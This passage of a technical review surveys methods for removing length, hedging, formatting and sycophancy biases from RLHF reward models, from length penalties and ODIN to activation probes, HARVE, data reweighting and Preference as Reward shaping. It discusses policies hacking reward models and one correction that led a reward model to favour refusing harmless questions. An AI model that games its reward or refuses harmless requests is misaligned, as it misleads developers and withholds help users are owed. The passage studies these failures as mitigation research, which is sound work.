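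Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, the average absolute correlation between score and length was 0.29 before correction, 0.21 with the fixed penalty and 0.02 with the fitted curve. Accuracy rose by an average of almost 3 points with the fitted curve and 3.11 points when the researchers applied the penalty before the curve. The few models that became less accurate lost about a point at most.

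These gains probably overstate the benefit. Always choosing the shorter answer scores 60% on RewardBench, so a correction that favors short answers would raise accuracy there even if it went too far. Indeed, the best average result came at $\gamma = 1.4$, which subtracts 40% more than the estimated bonus.

Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to train policies. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they took five answers, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and trained on these pairs with DPO. The table gives the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two of their four combinations of policy and reward model.

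| Policy and reward model | Original scores | Fixed penalty | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GRM | 41.0% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it with FsfairX | 62.8% | 67.5% | 69.5% |

In the first combination, the fitted curve also shortened the average answer from 2,438 to 1,858 characters, but most of the improvement in win rate came from the much simpler penalty. A regression adjusts the win rates for length, so the test shares some of the correction's assumptions.

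The same procedure works for other features that a program can count. When Huang and colleagues replaced length with the number of headers, lists and bold phrases, accuracy on RewardBench rose by 1.86 points on average.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also estimates the curve, but trains a small model to do so. It reports improvements with both best-of-N selection and DPO. The chosen and rejected answers in the DPO data were closer in length than with the baseline methods.

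The fitted curve pools answers to different prompts, so differences between prompts can look like a length bonus. If programming questions receive long answers with high scores, and greetings receive short answers with low scores, the correction will penalise the longer of two answers to a programming question for no reason. Fein and colleagues, whose pooled correlations came mostly from such differences, warn that such corrections may not carry over to best-of-N selection.

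### Separating length during training

A developer who can retrain the reward model may try to keep length out of the score from the start. To do this, two early methods add a second component that learns the length preference during reward model training, and discard that component before policy training.

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used two networks, which they call experts. The main expert had 7 billion parameters. The bias-only expert had 560 million parameters and a higher learning rate, and random noise added to its input obscured the meaning of the text. They expected this expert to learn little besides simple patterns such as length.

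During training, the method multiplies the outputs of the two experts. For preference probabilities, multiplying and rescaling them to add up to one is equivalent to adding the differences in score:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\Delta_{\mathrm{main}} + \Delta_{\mathrm{bias}}\big)$$

Suppose the chosen answer is much longer and the bias-only expert scores it two points higher. The combined probability is then 0.88 before the main expert has learned anything. The training signal is proportional to one minus this probability, so adding the bias-only expert reduces it from 0.50 to 0.12. The main expert therefore learns mostly from pairs that the bias-only expert gets wrong or scores about equally.

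The method does not require measuring length, but it assumes that whatever a small, noisy network learns is bias. That assumption is doubtful because, in tests with BLOOMZ models, the bias-only expert's accuracy was within a point of the main expert's, so it may well have learned some real signs of quality too.

The separation was also incomplete. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for a reward model based on BLOOMZ, and from 0.18 to 0.15 for one based on Alpaca. The policy trained from Alpaca wrote answers averaging 586 in length, compared with 689 when trained with an ordinary reward model and 513 before policy training. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model 57% of the time, counting ties as half. Shen and colleagues note that this human evaluation was small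 and that their method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it.

*ODIN* measures length directly and needs only one network. The network ends in two linear layers, or heads, which return a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. Training uses their sum to predict which answer the annotators chose, and adds a second loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{length}} = \big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

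where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation within a batch of training examples. This loss is lowest, at −1, when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. A further term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles. Policy training then uses only $r^Q$.

The length head lets the model account for annotators' preference for long answers without including that preference in the quality score. With two reinforcement-learning algorithms, policies trained on the quality score had higher win rates at a given length than policies trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary reward was capped or combined with a tuned length penalty. AI judges provided most of these ratings, so the evaluation compared policies at equal length.

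A reward model's score can depend strongly on length even when the Pearson correlation between the two is zero. This can happen when the score peaks at 200 tokens and falls for both shorter and longer answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) criticises correlation-based methods for this reason and proposes a penalty on mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships.

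### Equalising answers with and without the feature

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) replaces correlation with a comparison of entire distributions. For a factor $Z$ that is either present or absent, such as an opening compliment to the user, it compares the reward model's internal representations of answers with and without the factor. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In its usual squared form, it is

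$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(u,u')] + \mathbb{E}[k(v,v')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(u,v)]$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are independent draws from the first group, $v$ and $v'$ are draws from the second, and $k$ measures how similar two representations are. If the groups have the same distribution, members of different groups are on average as similar as members of the same group, and the result is zero. With a suitable $k$, it is zero only in that case.

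Training minimises the usual preference loss plus $\lambda$ times the discrepancy, so a larger $\lambda$ pushes the groups' representations closer together. The score distributions also become more similar, because the reward model computes scores from these representations. Length takes too many values to compare just two groups, so the method sorts answers into bins by length and adds up the discrepancies between all pairs of bins (45 pairs for ten bins). The penalty also covers nonlinear relationships across bins, but it does not act on differences within a bin.

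The method assumes that, as groups, answers with and without the factor are equally good. If correct answers tend to be longer, equal score distributions would require the reward model to ignore part of what makes them correct. Li and colleagues object that the constraint is too strict and may push groups of answers that really differ toward the same scores. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) objects more broadly that length penalties, separate length heads and invariance penalties of this kind are often effective but ad hoc, with no formal guarantee that the bias is gone.

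### When the correction goes too far

A reward model is overcorrected if the correction removes a justified preference for length. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) tested for this on WebGPT, using reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. They split the pairs by whether the annotators had chosen the longer or the shorter answer. They compared ordinary training with ODIN and with length balancing, which subsamples the training pairs and had been tried by Singhal and colleagues. The last row of the table shows their own method.

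| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Correlation of length and score | Errors where annotators chose the shorter answer | Errors where annotators chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Adaptive method (ALBM) | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

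Length balancing and ODIN removed most of the correlation with length and greatly reduced errors on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred. However, they more than doubled errors on pairs where the longer answer was preferred, and overall accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points. Bu and colleagues conclude that both methods suppress length too strongly.

Some of this shift would occur with any successful correction. A reward model that favours long answers is right on many pairs only because the longer answer won, and it loses that advantage when the bias is removed. Bu and colleagues call such pairs "length-sensitive", but they define them only by which answer was longer, without checking whether the question called for detail. The drop in overall accuracy is better evidence of overcorrection, but accuracy here means agreement with annotators, who may have favoured length for its own sake. If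 they did, a sound correction would also lower accuracy.

As a partly independent check, Bu and colleagues used PPO to train a policy on each reward model, then had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the policy from ordinary training.

| Reward model used | Average length | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length balancing | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
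| Adaptive method (ALBM) | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

The policy from ordinary training averaged 261, and the model before policy training averaged 198. Length balancing therefore made answers much shorter than they were before policy training, and these answers lost far more often than they won. This supports the claim that length balancing overcorrects. ODIN's narrow loss is weaker evidence of overcorrection, since GPT-4o may also favour longer answers.

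### Adjusting the correction to the prompt

Bu and colleagues argue that the mistake lies in treating length the same way for every prompt. A request to explain something "like I'm five" may call for a long answer, while a question about what makes garlic spicy needs a short one. Their alternative, ALBM (adaptive length bias mitigation), keeps the length score and lets the prompt determine its weight:

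$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + w(x)\, r^L(x,y)$$

The quality and length heads are trained much like ODIN's, with the same correlation loss and a term that keeps their weights orthogonal. Each of the two is also trained to predict the annotators' choices on its own. A third head takes only the prompt as input and outputs the weight $w(x)$, which it learns from the same preference pairs. The additional heads increase the time to compute a score by 0.75%.

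In the opening example, the quality scores are 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, and the length scores are 0.4 and 1.2. With a weight of 0.1 on length, suitable for a narrow factual question, A wins by 0.64 to 0.42. With a weight of 0.8, suitable for a request for explanation, B wins by 1.26 to 0.92. The two answers tie at a weight of 0.375. A fixed penalty applies one such weight to all prompts.

To test whether the weights were sensible, Bu and colleagues took questions from four online forums, on academia, cooking, baking and law. They lengthened the chosen answer and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. ALBM's sensitivity to length varied across the forums much as the correlation between length and human ratings did. ODIN was less sensitive to length than the ordinary reward model, and its sensitivity matched that correlation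 less closely.

On WebGPT, ALBM was a point more accurate than ordinary training, but this advantage mostly disappeared elsewhere.

| Test | Ordinary training | ODIN | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-static (dialogue) | 63.4% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 60.7% | 54.4% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-8B as base model | 64.5% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| Vicuna-13B as base model | 63.3% | 58.7% | 62.9% |

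ALBM beat ODIN in all four tests but beat ordinary training in only one. With Vicuna-13B, ODIN lost 4.6 points of accuracy while barely reducing the correlation between length and score, from 0.27 to 0.23. A method can therefore make a reward model less accurate without removing the bias it targets. Bu and colleagues add that policies do not exploit length with every model and dataset, so developers should check for the problem before correcting it.

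ALBM assumes less about length than the other methods because it allows the value of a longer answer to differ between prompts. But it still learns that value from annotators' choices. If annotators reward padding on legal questions, for example, the prompt head will learn to weight length heavily on those questions.

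## Removing a named bias from the model's activations or its training data

Some biases, such as those toward flattery or hedging, involve features that a program cannot count. To correct such a bias, a developer needs either pairs of answers that differ in that feature or a benchmark on which the bias causes errors. These examples can help locate the bias inside the reward model or identify the training pairs that produce it.

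### Finding the direction of a bias

A reward model first converts the prompt and answer into a long vector, the activation $h$. Its last layer, the reward head, then computes the score as a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, $r = w^\top h$, where $w$ is the vector of weights.

Fein and colleagues assume that a simple bias corresponds to one direction in the space of activations. To find the direction for hedging, they run the reward model on hedged answers and on the same answers without the hedge. They average the activations in each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one:

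$$p = \frac{\bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}}{\lVert \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}\rVert}$$

Both groups contain the same questions and answers, so differences in content cancel out and $p$, which they call a probe, mainly reflects the hedge. For length, the two groups are padded and concise correct solutions to the same maths problems. Most of the probes use about 500 examples. The correction then subtracts from every activation the part that lies along the probe:

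$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, nothing remains along $p$. The reward model needs no retraining.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. One answer has activation $h = (3, 1)$, the bias direction is $p = (1, 0)$, and the reward head is $w = (0.5, 1)$. The answer's score is $0.5 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 2.5$. Removing the part of $h$ along $p$ leaves $h' = (0, 1)$ and a score of 1. A second answer with activation $(1, 1.5)$ scores 2.0 before the removal and 1.5 after it, so the removal reverses the ranking.

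Editing the head instead of the activation gives the same result. The head's component along $p$ is 0.5. Without it the head is $(0, 1)$, and the first answer again scores 1. This works for any linear head, because

$$w^\top(h - p\,p^\top h) \;=\; w^\top h - (w^\top p)(p^\top h) \;=\; (w - p\,p^\top w)^\top h$$

The middle expression resembles a length penalty, except that the measurement comes from the network's activations rather than a token count. The term $p^\top h$ measures the feature, $w^\top p$ is the reward the head adds per unit of it, and the correction subtracts their product. If $w^\top p$ is zero, removing the direction doesn't change the reward, however clearly the activations show the feature. If better answers also tend to lie further along $p$, the correction removes some of the reward they deserve.

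### Length, hedging and position

The table shows how the correction affected the length and hedging biases of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had measured. The length column gives the accuracy on verbose correct solutions minus the accuracy on concise ones.

| Reward model | Length gap, before → after | Accuracy lost to a hedge, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | 9.4 → −3.6 |
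| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 |

The same procedure reduced DeBERTa's preference for padding and the newer models' penalty for it, although the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. The four newer models' accuracy on concise solutions changed by at most one percentage point. DeBERTa ended up at about 46% on both concise and padded solutions, slightly worse than guessing, so removing the bias did not make it able to judge maths.

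The hedging results are stronger, and they cover more than the average penalty. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of a correct MMLU answer above the hedged version at least 98% of the time, whether or not it could rank the answers to that question correctly. Afterwards, it scored the direct version higher 65% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 34% of the time on the others. Its remaining preference for directness therefore depends on whether it can rank the answers correctly, but it now scores a needless hedge higher on about a third of the questions it ranks correctly.

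Subtracting too much can destroy this kind of information. In a related experiment, Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the label the reward model preferred and whether it had picked the right answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at $\alpha = 1$ and fell to 0.01 at $\alpha = 1.5$. For Skywork-Llama-8B, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while half removal left it unchanged. A developer therefore has to tune the strength of the subtraction for each reward model.

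The results for position are much weaker than those for hedging. On multiple-choice maths problems, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four option positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B it fell only from 17.2 to 16.0, and for Skywork-Llama-8B it did not fall.

The corrections reduced general accuracy only slightly. On RewardBench 2, the average over the five models was 70.1% before any correction and 69.3% with several probes combined. Fein and colleagues treat a loss below 5 points as acceptable, which is generous because the benchmark's top five models are within about 5 points of each other.

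The scale of the scores can change far more than the ranking. Applying the hedging probe to one Skywork model reduced the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 points to 5.2. A developer would have to lower the KL coefficient to match the smaller scale before training a policy.

Fein and colleagues also tested the probes on data unlike the examples used to build them. On RewardBench 2, the length probe built from maths problems lowered the correlation between length and DeBERTa's score from 0.61 to 0.07. For the hedging probe, they took 257 cases in which the correction changed the preferred answer and had GPT-5.1 rate the uncertainty of both answers from 1 to 10. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29, against 2.40 for those preferred before. Because these tests used new prompts but the same biases, they give no reason to expect that a length probe, for instance,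 would also reduce flattery.

### Biases that resist a linear correction

The correction failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues built the probe by contrasting answers that agreed with a user's suggestion with answers that did not. On questions from BIG-bench, a broad collection of tasks, removing the probe's direction reduced the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B followed wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced how often a right suggestion helped on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On maths problems, AllenAI-Llama-8B became worse in both respects. The rate at which it followed wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and the rate at which it benefited from right ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

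Fein and colleagues tested whether the activations of five models distinguish justified from unjustified agreement. They trained a linear classifier to separate the two and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. The AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 across the models, where 0.5 is chance. If both kinds of agreement largely share a direction, removing it will suppress both.

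On this basis, they divide biases into low-complexity ones (length, hedging and position), which a linear correction works on, and high-complexity ones (sycophancy and the preference for particular models' writing styles), which it doesn't. To support this division, they removed the direction the classifier had found and trained a new classifier. For length in AllenAI-Llama-8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so a single direction held almost everything a linear classifier could use. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B it fell only from 1.00 to 0.77, so even length can occupy several directions.

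This test does not reliably predict whether the correction will work. For position in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the AUC also fell from 0.89 to 0.51, but projection hardly reduced the bias. One possible reason is that position affects how earlier layers evaluate the options, and editing the final activation cannot undo that.

There is less evidence on writing style. The classifiers separated styles with an AUC between 0.66 and 0.85, and removing one direction lowered this to between 0.53 and 0.62, a result similar to that for the tractable biases. Fein and colleagues report no scores after projecting style out. They argue that style is too entangled with content for a simple correction, which is plausible but not yet shown.

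### HARVE: editing the head along several directions

*HARVE* uses the equivalence between projecting activations and editing the head. Liu and colleagues start from the pairs of good and hacked answers in RewardHackBench. For each reward model, they choose the three or four legal and compliance flaws on which it does worst, and proceed as follows:

1. For each flaw, take the roughly 20 training pairs and keep only those in which the reward model prefers the hacked answer.
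2. Subtract the good answer's activation from the hacked answer's, average the differences, and scale the result to length one. This gives one direction per flaw.
3. Use singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions $U$ that span the same space, since the directions for different flaws may overlap.
4. Replace the reward head with $w_{\mathrm{new}} = w - \alpha\, U U^\top w$.

Keeping only the pairs that fool the model ensures that the head currently rewards each direction. In every such pair, the hacked answer scores higher, so $w^\top(h_{\mathrm{hacked}} - h_{\mathrm{good}})$ and its average over the pairs are positive.

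The table shows how often each model preferred the good answer, before and after the edit. The last column gives accuracy on the Hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the incorrect answer is more elaborate.

| Reward model | $\alpha$ | Targeted flaws | Other flaws | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 56.9 → 62.0 |
| InternLM2 (1.8B) | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
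| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 (8B) | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
| InternLM2 (20B) | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 62.7 → 63.8 |

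The gains average 24.0 points on targeted flaws, 1.0 on other flaws and 5.3 on RM-Bench Hard. RM-Mistral accounts for almost half of the RM-Bench Hard average. In their text, Liu and colleagues give lower averages of 21.1 for targeted flaws and 2.4 for RM-Bench. They also state that all eight models improved on the other flaws, but three got slightly worse.

HARVE therefore helps much more with the flaws it was designed for than with others. For comparison, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each reward model on the same pairs mixed with general preference data. The better of two mixtures gained only about 7 points on targeted flaws, but 2.2 points on the others, twice HARVE's gain. The improvement on RM-Bench is better evidence that HARVE helps more broadly, though Liu and colleagues consulted that benchmark when choosing $\alpha$. That improvement was also uneven, with GRM-Llama-3.2 rising from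 32% to 64% on chat but falling from 36% to 29% on maths.

The values of $\alpha$ are all above 1, so the edit reverses the head's weight on the directions instead of only removing it. In the two-dimensional example, $\alpha = 2.5$ would change the head's weight on the bias from 0.5 to −0.75, and the first answer's score from 2.5 to −1.25. The edited head penalises whatever distinguishes hacked answers from good ones in the examples. That helps on RewardHackBench, where the hacked answer is always worse, but could lower the scores of good answers that share some of those traits.

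This may also explain why HARVE improved results on sycophantic answers in all eight models, even though Fein and colleagues had found sycophancy hard to remove. RewardHackBench contains no cases in which agreeing with the user is right, so a head that penalised all agreement would do well on it.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether their hacking directions merely captured length. They computed a general style direction by contrasting long and short good answers. Removing only this direction lowered accuracy on targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the rest of each hacking direction raised accuracy by 5.3 points, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. They conclude that style and flaw-specific signals interact, but a simpler explanation may be that accuracy changes only when a pair's ranking flips. Two partial corrections can each leave the wrong answer narrowly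 ahead when the full correction would not.

### Editing sparse features or single neurons

A probe combines everything that differs between two groups of answers into one direction. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) works with smaller units. It uses a sparse autoencoder, whose features add up to roughly the original activation, with only a few active for any given text:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

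Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(h)$ is its strength and $b$ is a constant. SteerRM compares Markdown and plain-text versions of answers to identify formatting features, and suppresses those features while the reward model runs. Suppressing a feature changes only the activations where it is active, whereas a projection alters every activation with any component along the probe. The method needs no retraining, but needs a sparse autoencoder trained on the same underlying language model.

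Across six reward models, SteerRM raised accuracy on RM-Bench Hard by an average of 7.3 points. Wang and colleagues report that the largest gain in the main experiment was 10.3 points, for the Llama-based Tulu-3-8B-RM, which lost 5.5 points on Easy and gained 1.6 overall. Results depended considerably on the examples used to identify features. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B gained 9.2 points on Hard when the examples were separately written pairs, compared with 13.2 when they were RM-Bench's own answers. All these figures concern length and formatting, so they provide little evidence about flattery or hedging.

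Shinoda and colleagues (ACL 2026) intervene on individual neurons, which are single entries of an activation vector. In the two-dimensional example, the bias direction $(1, 0)$ coincides with the first neuron, so setting that neuron to zero has the same effect as the projection. If the direction were $(0.6, 0.8)$, the bias would be spread over both neurons, and setting either one to zero would leave part of the bias in place and remove some unrelated information. Neuron-level editing therefore depends on the bias being concentrated in a few neurons.

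### Patterning: reweighting the training pairs

Editing activations leaves the training data unchanged. Patterning, the method of Wang and colleagues, instead reweights the training pairs and retrains the reward model. The developer specifies how losses on a benchmark should change, without describing the bias.

The method needs an estimate of how each training pair affects those losses. Retraining the model once per pair would be far too expensive, so Wang and colleagues sample many slightly altered versions of the trained network, all of which stay close to the original and still fit the training data reasonably well. For pair $j$ and benchmark split $i$, they compute

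$$\chi_{ij} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the loss on the split, $\ell_j$ the loss on the pair and $L$ the average training loss, and the covariance runs over the sampled versions. Suppose the versions that do unusually well on a certain pair also do well on the Hard split. The covariance is then positive and $\chi_{ij}$ is negative, which predicts that giving the pair more weight will lower the Hard loss. They call $\chi_{ij}$ a susceptibility.

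The developer next chooses a target $d\mu$, the desired change in each loss. Wang and colleagues used $(2, -1, -2)$ for Easy, Normal and Hard, which asks for a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on the other two. The weight of each training pair is

$$\rho_j = 1 + \eta\,(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. The matrix $\chi$ has three rows and 74,508 columns, one per training pair, so many different reweightings would produce the same predicted change. The pseudo-inverse $\chi^{\dagger}$ selects the smallest. If a weight comes out negative, as happened for 5.3% of pairs, the method swaps the chosen and rejected answers and uses the weight's absolute value.

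Some of the pairs that gained weight come from a dataset designed to counter style bias. In one pair, the prompt is a request for a way to reduce water pollution. The chosen answer is a single sentence about disposing of paint and oil properly, and the rejected one is a long formatted list about air pollution. A model that rewards length and formatting would score the rejected answer higher.

The calculation strictly applies only to small changes in weight, and these changes were not small. Wang and colleagues therefore use it to set the direction of the changes and find their strength by experiment. They also tried a finer target with 15 losses, one for each combination of difficulty and subject area. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over five training runs.

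| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Target with three losses | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Target with 15 losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three losses, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard, fell by 14.0 on Easy and fell by only 0.4 overall. The new weights favoured pairs with shorter chosen answers, but length alone cannot explain the result. When Wang and colleagues reweighted pairs only by the difference in word count, accuracy on Hard rose to 72.0%, but accuracy on Easy fell to 46.3% and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points. They did not optimise this weighting, so a milder version might have done better.

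### A side effect on harmless questions

Accuracy fell most on prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. In each pair, the correct response answers the question and the incorrect one refuses. On the Easy version of these pairs, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Because patterning assigns a weight to every training pair, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause in the data. They found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. 27% of them had their labels swapped, so retraining on those pairs taught the model to prefer refusing a harmless request. Length accounted for about 60% of the reduction in weight, since other pairs with a much longer chosen answer also received lower weights.

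To test the explanation, they reset the weights of the 2,112 pairs to 1 and trained again. Accuracy on Easy fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and the gain on Hard across all subjects remained, at 14.6 points. Being able to make this kind of repair is an advantage over editing activations, where an unwanted side effect is not traceable to particular examples. The target with 15 losses avoided most of the regression without this repair, losing only 1.7 points on the harmless questions. However, it swapped the labels of 18% of all pairs and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

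The weights also work for other models in the same family. Wang and colleagues reused the weights from the three-loss target without computing new susceptibilities. Accuracy on Hard rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and by 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but accuracy on Easy fell by 17.7 and 16.0 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on Hard rose by only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Transfer within a family matters because estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors.

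Patterning could in principle target any bias that a benchmark can measure, and Wang and colleagues suggest contrasting more and less sycophantic datasets. So far, they have tested patterning only on length and formatting. They used RewardBench 2 to check general accuracy, but they also consulted it when choosing the target, so the check was not fully independent.

### Does worse accuracy on Easy count as removing a bias?

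A reward model that loses a bias also loses the accuracy that came from it. Without a style bias, Gemma 2 9B should score about 71% on Easy and Hard, as it does on Normal. Its accuracy would fall by about 17 points on Easy and rise by about 28 on Hard. Patterning with three losses lowered accuracy on Easy and raised it on Hard, narrowing the gap between them from 45 points to 17.

The overall averages hide large differences between subjects, though. The table gives accuracies after patterning with three losses.

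| Subject | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 65.5% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Code | 73.2% | 52.9% | 29.4% |
| Maths | 77.3% | 58.4% | 35.2% |
| Harmless prompts that sound dangerous | 52.2% | 75.4% | 89.1% |

On chat, patterning closed the gap between Easy and Hard without lowering accuracy on Normal, so it is reasonable to say that it removed a bias. On code, the original bias is almost unchanged. On the harmless prompts, the model now favours short refusals, a new bias in the opposite direction. The target of a higher loss on Easy cannot prevent this, because a model can reach it by ignoring style, penalising elaborate answers or judging those pairs less well in general.

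Accuracy on Hard alone is therefore weak evidence that a correction has worked, because a head that penalises elaborate answers would also do well on those pairs. The evidence for HARVE has this weakness, since Liu and colleagues tested it on only the Hard pairs of RM-Bench.

A reward model can score higher on Hard without scoring lower on Easy. Skywork-Llama-8B, trained on a large curated dataset, scores 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard. But it has a strong bias against hedging, which RM-Bench does not test.

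## Limiting the reward without naming a bias

Probes, edited heads and reweighted data all require examples of the bias. A developer without any can instead limit how much reward the policy gets for a high score. This is a form of reward shaping, which means changing the reward signal after the reward model is trained. A length penalty is also reward shaping, but it targets only one named feature, while a limit on the reward affects everything that raises the score, including real improvements.

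Limiting the reward makes sense if the highest scores are the least reliable. A reward model learns from ordinary answers, so an answer that scores far above them may be excellent or may exploit a flaw in the model. A second approach trains several reward models and treats an answer's score as less reliable when the models disagree.

### Preference as Reward

The best-studied limit is Preference as Reward (PAR), which Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. For each prompt, the reference model also writes an answer, $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The policy then trains on

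$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}}(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

The difference inside the brackets is the centred score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its sigmoid is the reward model's probability that the policy's answer is better than the reference answer. With several reference answers, PAR averages these probabilities. Fu and colleagues used ten by default, but one worked about as well. Training on $\sigma(r)$, without a reference, worked much worse.

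PAR follows two design principles. First, the reward should be bounded. In the paper's PPO runs, capping the score and raising the KL coefficient tenfold each lowered the score but raised the win rate. Second, the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so its centred scores begin near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. With a steeper sigmoid shifted three points to the right, the policy learned slowly at first and later hacked the reward anyway.

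Suppose padding an answer adds one point to its score. The table shows how much the reward rises under different kinds of shaping, depending on the centred score before padding.

| Shaping | Centred score −4 | Centred score 0 | Centred score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ceiling at 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Min-max, scores spanning 10 points | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.970 | 0.380 | 0.011 |
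| PAR | 0.029 | 0.231 | 0.011 |

Min-max shaping rescales scores so that the lowest seen so far becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which bounds the reward but never makes it level off. Log-sigmoid shaping takes the logarithm of the sigmoid, which levels off at the top but has no lower bound, so improving a very bad answer still raises the reward a lot. In practice it also centres on a higher value, the 85th percentile of the reference answers' scores. PAR rewards a one-point gain about 20 times less at a centred score of 4 than at 0, whether the gain comes from padding or real improvement.

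Fu and colleagues also found that the reward model's preference probability tracked the win rate only up to a probability of about 0.8, above which the relationship weakened. That probability corresponds to a centred score of only 1.4. Raising the score by one point from there still adds 0.116 to the reward, half of what the same increase adds from zero, so PAR still rewards a policy for moving into the unreliable range.

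### What the bound does to training

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward a partly written answer will receive. The policy's updates depend on the gap between this prediction and the actual reward, so a poor critic makes the updates erratic. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards vary too much for the critic to fit.

They prove that if the reward at every token lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the total discounted reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the value they used, this limit is one million, so it guarantees very little. A simpler argument gives a much tighter bound: PAR gives its reward only once, at the end of the answer, and a quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. The KL penalty adds some variation. An unshaped score has no such limit, and the critic's loss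 was more stable with PAR than without it.

The bound also restricts the best possible policy. Substituting the shaped reward into the formula for the optimum gives

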